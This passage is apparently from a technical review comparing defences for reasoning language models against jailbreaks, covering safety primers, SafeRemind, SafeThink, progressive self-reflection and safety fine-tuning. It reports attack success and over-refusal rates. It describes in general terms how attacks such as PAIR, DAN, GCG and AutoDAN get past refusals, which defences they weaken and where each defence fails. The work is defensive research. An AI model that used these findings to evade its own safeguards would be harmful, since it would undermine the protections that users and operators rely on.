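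| Method | Average attack success rate | Accuracy on reasoning questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 44.0% | 63.5% |
| Primer | 31.8% | 60.9% |
| ZeroThink | 31.1% | 54.4% |
| LessThink | 31.8% | 53.0% |
| SafeThink (their own method) | 5.3% | 63.5% |

The three-response rule makes every method look worse than scoring a single response would. If the three responses were independent, a model that responded harmfully 12% of the time would score about 32%. But the rule applies to every method, so it can't explain why the primer did so much worse than SafeThink.

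In one example, a user asks how to hide malicious code in a harmless-looking file. The model begins with the safety sentence, then restates the request and starts planning how to avoid suspicion, without referring to safety again.

*First Token Matters* (2026) suggests why methods of this kind struggle. Its method, SafeToken, also acts at the start of the reasoning and has limited robustness against strong jailbreaks. According to the paper, this is because these prompts often change the model's internal assessment of whether the request is harmful. Restoring the tendency to refuse helps only if the model still assesses the request as harmful.

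A primer should have the same weakness, but that probably doesn't explain all its failures. In most of the unsafe WildJailbreak cases that Mao and colleagues analysed, the model had recognised the risk. Many jailbreaks therefore seem to work by giving the model a reason to proceed, which a sentence about safety could in principle counter.

Both tests of the prefilled primer used ready-made prompts. Nobody seems to have published a test in which an attacker sees the primed model's replies and revises the request. Such an attacker would probably succeed more often than the ready-made prompts did.

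### Training the model to write the primer

In the trained version, the model learns to produce the primer when it reads a harmful request. Each training example consists of a harmful prompt, the start tag and the sentence "Let's think about safety first". If $v_1, \ldots, v_8$ are the primer's tokens and $x$ is the prompt, training on one example lowers

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{8} \log P(v_i \mid [x, v_{<i}])$$

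so only these eight tokens affect the weights. The example stops there, without an end tag, and the model gets no demonstration of what to think next or whether to refuse.

Jeung and colleagues trained the 8B model on 40 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and 40 mathematics problems with solutions written by R1. The mathematics examples help the model keep its normal reasoning when a request is harmless. Training took 20 steps of four examples each, so the model saw every example once. They trained the 7B model on 400 harmful prompts and no mathematics problems.

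Training took 1.5 minutes for the 8B model and 4.1 minutes for the 7B. Jeung and colleagues also ran Direct Refusal, which teaches the model to refuse without reasoning, and SafeChain, which trains it on complete, safe reasoning traces and answers. These two methods took seven to nine hours, mainly because they ran for 10,000 steps.

The table shows attack success rates for the 8B model. DAN is a collection of jailbreaks from online communities, and Trigger covers 13 types of jailbreak. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request after each failed attempt, here for up to three rounds. The attack in the last row inserts text favouring compliance into the model's reasoning.

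| Attack | Prompts | Unmodified | Direct Refusal | SafeChain | Trained primer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAN | 300 | 82.7% | 66.7% | 57.0% | 5.7% |
| PAIR | 80 | 95.0% | 88.5% | 91.3% | 26.3% |
| Trigger | 400 | 50.8% | 38.8% | 35.5% | 2.0% |
| Translation into nine languages | 720 | 16.4% | 19.3% | 62.9% | 1.2% |
| Contrary text in the reasoning | 1,000 | 18.1% | 25.7% | 15.9% | 8.6% |

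The trained primer did best against every attack. It cut the average success rate across the five attacks from 52.6% to 8.8%. The average was 48% or higher with Direct Refusal and SafeChain, and between 37% and 62% with three defences designed for ordinary chat models.

PAIR was the most successful attack on the trained model. It was also the only one that adapted to the model's responses, which makes it the most realistic test of a determined attacker. The measured rate of 26.3% comes from only 80 prompts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 36%, and allowing more than three rounds of rewriting would presumably raise it. Jeung and colleagues acknowledge that highly optimised jailbreaks remain a weakness.

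The DAN result may make the method look somewhat better than it is. The training prompts came from WildJailbreak, whose disguises copy tactics from real conversations, and DAN also consists of jailbreaks that people shared online. Forty examples are too few to teach a model every tactic, but they may be enough for it to associate this style of writing with the primer.

Anyone with access to a model's reasoning can also push the model towards compliance, so the last row matters for operators who might share that access. But the test is weak. Its prompts came from BeaverTails, where the unmodified 8B model scored 36.2 in the ordinary test, twice its score with the contrary text. If both tests were scored the same way, the contrary text made the model safer.

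### What training adds to the same sentence

The trained primer also did better than the prefilled one on requests without a jailbreak, even though the words are identical.

| Model | StrongREJECT, prefilled | StrongREJECT, trained | BeaverTails, prefilled | BeaverTails, trained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 7B | 14.8 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 12.7 |
| Llama 8B | 9.8 | 0.0 | 20.7 | 7.7 |

Training the model to write the sentence reduces harmful answers more than prefilling does, even though prefilling already guarantees that every trace begins with it. So the training must also change what the model does after the sentence.

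The trained model repeats the primer later in its reasoning. The 8B model wrote it an average of 0.22 times per problem on MATH500, 1.71 times per request on StrongREJECT and more than eight times per request under PAIR. Jeung and colleagues' training examples contain the primer only at the start, but the model seems to have learned to write it whenever the text looks dangerous, including text it has written itself.

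They interpret the repetitions as the model correcting itself as its reasoning drifts towards harm. In one example, a request for an essay has a hidden discriminatory purpose, and the sentence reappears before the trace turns harmful. But the repetitions could also result from harder prompts and longer traces, and the safety gain could come from other changes in the weights. Blocking the sentence everywhere except at the start of the trained model's reasoning would distinguish between these explanations.

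The wording of the trained sentence also matters. The copies of the 8B model trained to open with a warning or a refusal did badly on MATH500, and they solved only 9 and 11 of the 30 AIME24 problems, compared with 16 for the unmodified model and 15 for the one with the usual primer.

Jeung and colleagues did not test the trained model for needless refusals either. The model rarely wrote the primer on mathematics problems, which is encouraging, but its training data included no harmless requests that sound dangerous.

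### Openings that are not about safety

Training a model on a fixed opening does not necessarily make it safe. For *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?*, Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2026) fine-tuned three models distilled from R1 on 1,000 safe responses to harmful prompts, adding a stock opening phrase to 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the examples. The phrases resemble "Certainly! Here's a revised, well-reasoned [explanation]" and describe the quality of the response without mentioning harm.

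The table compares the share of safe responses after training with no phrases and with a phrase in every example.

| Model | WildJailbreak, none | WildJailbreak, all | StrongREJECT, none | StrongREJECT, all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 1.5B | 40.0% | 40.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 60.4% | 62.4% | 23.0% | 26.0% |
| Llama 8B | 60.0% | 64.4% | 36.0% | 41.0% |

The largest gain on WildJailbreak was 6 points, in the 8B model with phrases in half of the examples. With about 200 prompts per benchmark, that is little more than one standard error, so the phrases may have had no effect on safety. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions fell by 4.5 to 9 points when every example had a phrase.

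Tomar and colleagues argue that the phrases influence training because they are hard for the model to predict. The average loss on words such as "logically" was around 10 to 11, compared with 2 to 4 for all tokens, and a higher loss leads to larger changes in the weights. This could explain why a few tokens have a noticeable effect, but not why they would make the model behave more safely.

It is also unclear where the phrases were placed. The paper describes them as openings of responses, but its formula puts them before the user's prompt, where they would work more like a system prompt than a trained primer. In either case, the gains were small, while in *SAFEPATH* 40 harmful prompts paired with a sentence about safety had a far larger effect.

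### Reminders triggered by confidence

A fixed primer appears once, before the model has written anything about the request. Kim and colleagues developed SafeRemind to choose a later moment. Their software watches the model's entropy, a measure of how uncertain it is about the next token:

$$H = -\sum_{v} p_v \log p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the probability of token $v$. If the model gives one token a probability of 90% and another 10%, the entropy is 0.33 with natural logarithms. If two tokens are equally likely, it is 0.69.

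The procedure has four steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning as usual until it reaches the end of a line.
2. The software calculates the entropy of the next token.
3. If the entropy is below 0.5 and the software has not yet used its allowance, it inserts a safety reminder chosen at random from a prepared set. The default allowance is one reminder per response.
4. The model continues from the reminder and eventually writes its answer.

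Kim and colleagues chose low entropy after labelling segments of reasoning traces. Segments in which the model questions a request were common in safe responses and almost absent from unsafe ones, and they often came just before the model began to refuse. Entropy averaged 1.30 before these segments and 1.47 before others. Kim and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign that the model has committed to a direction and needs a chance to reconsider.

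This evidence is only loosely connected to the method. The average entropy before the model's own questions is far above the 0.5 threshold that triggers a reminder. Low entropy also indicates confidence rather than danger, and a model can be confident in the middle of a harmless calculation. SafeRemind therefore times its reminder to the model's confidence, but it doesn't check whether the request is harmful.

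Without an attack, the reminder raised the share of safe answers on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 45% to 90.5% for the 7B Qwen distillation and from 57.5% to 95% for the 8B Llama distillation. Kim and colleagues then ran four attacks on the JailbreakBench requests. Two of them, GCG and AutoDAN, search automatically for wording that gets past a model's refusals. The table shows results for the 7B model, with Llama-Guard 3 judging safety.

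| Attack | Safe, unmodified | Safe, SafeRemind | Refusal phrase, unmodified | Refusal phrase, SafeRemind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 53% | 90% | 52% | 82% |
| DeepInception | 62% | 97% | 8% | 87% |
| PAIR | 68% | 91% | 13% | 47% |
| GCG | 57% | 90% | 33% | 75% |
| AutoDAN | 44% | 88% | 44% | 86% |

SafeRemind's Llama-Guard safety scores barely fell under attack. But the unmodified model's scores rose slightly under three of the four attacks, which suggests that these scores miss something. Under DeepInception, the unmodified model's refusal rate fell from 52% to 8% while its safety score rose. Many of its answers were probably stories that contained neither a refusal nor usable instructions.

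SafeRemind looks worse against PAIR when measured by refusal phrases. Fewer than half of the answers contained one, compared with 82% without an attack. Some of the answers without one may still have been harmless, but PAIR clearly made the model less likely to refuse. SafeRemind did well against DeepInception and AutoDAN on both measures.

SafeRemind also raised the 7B model's refusal rate on harmless XSTest requests from 4.4% to 19.2%, compared with 31.6% when a reminder was always placed in the thinking block. With SafeRemind, the number of harmful answers avoided equals the number of needless refusals added when 29% of requests are harmful, compared with 37% when a reminder is always placed. Allowing four reminders per response raised the safety score to 97% and needless refusals to 24.4%.

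Kim and colleagues also had the model write a reminder tailored to each request. These reminders raised the share of safe JailbreakBench answers to only 68%, compared with 90% for the prepared texts. Kim and colleagues found that the tailored reminders were often ambiguous because the harmful request had influenced their wording. Macar and colleagues had found that sentences a model generates redirect its reasoning better than handwritten ones. The results may differ because Macar and colleagues selected generated sentences that had the right meaning, whereas Kim and colleagues relied on the model to produce that meaning itself.

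### Steering when the reasoning turns harmful

SafeThink, the method by Ghosal and colleagues, checks for danger. The model proposes one reasoning step at a time, and Llama-Guard 3 scores the trace so far from −1 to 1. If the score is at least 0, the software keeps the step. Otherwise, it discards the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and has the model try again. A harmless request can therefore pass through without any inserted text.

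The phrase came from a search. GPT-4 read unsafe traces and proposed short corrections, and Ghosal and colleagues looked for one that made safe steps likely while changing the model's other behaviour as little as possible. In simplified form, they wanted the phrase $s$ that solves

$$\min_s D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid z, s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid z)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad P(\text{safe step} \mid z, s) \ge \rho$$

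where $z$ is the prompt and the trace so far, $\pi$ gives the model's probabilities for the next step, $\rho$ is the required chance of a safe step, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart two probability distributions are.

Adding the phrase works better than giving the model more tries without it. When Ghosal and colleagues drew up to 20 candidate steps without the phrase, even the safest fell below the threshold in the three models they tested. With the phrase, two candidates could be enough. Under attack, the models had almost no chance of returning to safe reasoning on their own, but they could reason safely when prompted to. In the plain-language summary of their paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Ghosal and colleagues describe the models' sense of right and wrong as buried rather than erased.

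To find out how long the steering had to last, they allowed it only in the first $m$ steps. In three models, each facing a different set of attacks, the attack success rate fell steeply within the first three steps, often within two, and then levelled off. They attribute this to harmful plans forming early in the trace and then becoming more detailed.

The full SafeThink method cut the success rate of attacks on R1-Onevision from 69.1% to 5.7% on the Hades benchmark. The fixed primer lowered that rate by at most 25.3 points. SafeThink took 0.1 to 1.2 seconds longer per response than the primer. Average accuracy on the reasoning questions stayed at 63.5%.

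Even if the first few steps of reasoning are decisive, a primer placed before them may work less well than SafeThink because it is inserted only once. After the safety sentence, the model can still write a harmful step and continue, as in the malicious code example. SafeThink removes that step and repeats its phrase if the reasoning turns harmful again. The trained primer can also reappear during a trace, which may partly explain why it outperforms the prefilled one.

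The comparison is still uneven, because SafeThink uses a safety classifier and the primer does not. An operator with such a classifier could use it to block requests or answers, so it would be fairer to compare SafeThink with a primer combined with a filter. Ghosal and colleagues also developed their phrase on 500 samples from the same four benchmarks they used for the final tests. This probably gave the phrase some advantage, though three words can't be closely fitted to particular prompts.

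### A comparison on equal terms

Ri and colleagues tested a third adaptive method, progressive self-reflection (PSR), which Phan, Li and Lei proposed in 2025. In their version, the software pauses after every 32 tokens of reasoning and asks the model whether the text so far is harmful. If the answer is yes, the software discards those 32 tokens and the model generates replacements. The software checks at most four times, so PSR covers at most the first 128 tokens kept. The questions do not stay in the trace.

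The next table compares PSR, SafeRemind and the fixed primer on the same prompts with the same four classifiers. Each cell gives the attack success rate followed by the over-refusal rate.

| Model | No method | Fixed primer | SafeRemind | PSR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 6.0 | 68.2 / 13.5 | 80.8 / 11.0 | 86.9 / 6.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 21.2 | 30.7 / 49.1 | 32.5 / 44.9 | 38.0 / 43.5 |
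| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 38.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 33.3 / 70.4 | 32.7 / 70.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 / 44.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 | 21.3 / 49.2 | 29.8 / 42.7 |

The adaptive methods did not clearly beat the primer in any model. In Qwen3, $d'$, which measures how well a model tells harmful requests from harmless ones, was 0.63 with the primer, 0.36 with SafeRemind and 0.42 with PSR. In each of the other models, the three methods differed by about 0.1 or less, which could be chance.

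SafeRemind is meant to make the model reconsider, but in Olmo it reduced the average number of switches between refusal and compliance from 1.43 per trace to 0.30, a larger drop than the primer caused. The reminder seems to have settled the model's decision more often than it made the model reconsider.

For Phi-4, a sentence at the start, a sentence in the middle and a procedure that leaves no safety text in the trace all led to almost the same two error rates. This similarity is suspicious, and part of the change may come from something the methods share, such as how the software opens or interrupts the thinking block. Running each procedure with a neutral sentence, or with random rejections for PSR, would test this.

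Ri and colleagues' version of SafeRemind also differed from the original. It inserted a short question about harmful content up to three times, when entropy dropped sharply compared with the previous ten tokens. The published method inserts reminders at the end of a line, uses a fixed threshold and, by default, adds only one. Its reminders can also be much more explicit, with a list of forbidden content. The comparison therefore shows that one reasonable version of the idea gives no advantage, but the published version might still do better.

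### Safety training in the same study

Ri and colleagues also fine-tuned the four models with six existing safety methods. For three of the models, the table gives the attack success rate, the over-refusal rate and, in brackets, the $d'$ calculated from them.

| Method | What the model learns from | Qwen3-8B | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No training | – | 86.9 / 6.0 (0.43) | 47.3 / 38.5 (0.36) | 26.5 / 44.9 (0.76) |
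| STAR-1 | 1,000 traces that apply safety policies | 41.0 / 45.5 (0.34) | 35.8 / 45.3 (0.48) | 71.7 / 14.8 (0.47) |
| SafeKey | Similar traces, with extra weight on the sentence where they turn to safety | 56.3 / 28.0 (0.42) | 52.7 / 33.5 (0.36) | 71.0 / 19.4 (0.31) |
| R1-ACT | Traces with an explicit assessment of harm | 57.0 / 37.8 (0.13) | 53.5 / 39.2 (0.19) | 54.6 / 46.7 (−0.03) |
| ThinkSafe | The model's own safe traces | 30.9 / 44.6 (0.63) | 40.8 / 40.8 (0.47) | 18.8 / 52.3 (0.83) |
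| RAPO | Rewards for safety reasoning that matches the risk | 34.7 / 35.0 (0.78) | 55.4 / 53.4 (−0.22) | 44.0 / 67.5 (−0.30) |
| STAIR | Preferences between safer and less safe reasoning | 53.8 / 45.3 (0.02) | 47.5 / 38.8 (0.35) | 26.4 / 68.6 (0.15) |

All six methods made Qwen3 refuse far more harmful requests, but also far more harmless ones. Ri and colleagues conclude that training generally moves models along this trade-off without improving it. Of the 18 combinations in the table, nine lowered $d'$ by more than 0.1 and only four raised it by that much, so the conclusion mostly holds.

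ThinkSafe and RAPO were exceptions. ThinkSafe did not reduce $d'$ in any of the three models, possibly because a model learns more easily from traces in its own style. RAPO gave the best result in Qwen3 and did even better in Olmo, where it lowered attack success to 17.7% with an over-refusal rate of 49.9%. The fixed primer left attack success at 30.7% with nearly the same over-refusal rate, so training was clearly better for that model. But RAPO raised both rates in Phi-4 and GPT-OSS.

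Safety training can also undo earlier safety training. After training on STAR-1, the success rate of attacks on GPT-OSS rose from 26.5% to 71.7%. OpenAI had already trained the model to apply written policies in its reasoning, and STAR-1's reasoning traces, which came from another source, may have replaced that habit with a weaker one. A prefilled primer carries less of this risk because an operator can remove it.

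The six methods do not include the trained primer from *SAFEPATH*, so its strong results against DAN and PAIR come only from its developers' own tests on two R1 distillations. Mao and colleagues did use it as a baseline on WildJailbreak, the source of most of Ri and colleagues' harmful prompts. Their main benchmarks cover harmful requests, jailbreaks and reasoning, but not needless refusals.

### Why developers' own results look better

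Measured compliance depends heavily on the choice of judge. *Self-Guard* (Zheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested several defences on WildJailbreak and FORTRESS, the same two sources of harmful prompts that Ri and colleagues used. With Llama-Guard 3 as the judge, unmodified Qwen3-8B complied with 40.3% of the WildJailbreak prompts. Under Ri and colleagues' stricter standard, which counts only a refusal as safe, the figure was 85.7%. A defence that makes answers vaguer without making the model refuse can look effective when judged by Llama-Guard 3 but useless under the stricter standard.

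The table shows more of the results for Qwen3-8B. In the prompt reminder, instructions to be responsible and avoid harmful content appear both before and after the request. ReasoningGuard is the method that uses attention to decide where to insert its text.

| Method | WildJailbreak, attack success | FORTRESS, attack success | PAIR, attack success | XSTest, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.3% | 52.2% | 53.0% | 0.831 |
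| STAR-1 | 13.0% | 25.6% | 7.0% | 0.884 |
| SafeKey | 12.3% | 20.8% | 14.0% | 0.893 |
| ReasoningGuard | 8.5% | 14.8% | 6.0% | 0.913 |
| Prompt reminder | 10.4% | 19.2% | 9.0% | 0.926 |
| Self-Guard | 8.0% | 16.0% | 5.0% | 0.920 |

In tests by Ri and colleagues, STAR-1 raised over-refusal from 6.0% to 45.5%, although it improved the same model's XSTest score. One reason for the difference is that F1 on XSTest can rise when a model refuses more harmful requests, even if it also answers somewhat fewer harmless ones. Another is that XSTest is easy for recent models. Ri and colleagues used harmless prompts that other researchers had selected because models tend to refuse them, which makes over-refusal caused by a defence much easier to see.

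Developers also choose what to compare their method with. The prompt reminder did about as well as the two training methods against these attacks, and it needs no access to the model's reasoning. Self-Guard starts with this reminder, then strengthens its effect by adding a fixed direction to the model's activations. The activation step lowered attack success by only 2 to 4 points. If the table had left out the prompt reminder, that step would appear to account for most of the drop in attack success from 40.3% to 8.0%.

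A method's developers also usually give it its best settings. Kim and colleagues chose SafeRemind's threshold and number of reminders by balancing safety against needless refusals on benchmarks that also appear in their main results. Other researchers may change the method's details, as Ri and colleagues did, or apply it to models that need different settings. The developers' figures therefore probably overstate how well the method would work on a new model, while an outside comparison with untuned settings may understate it.
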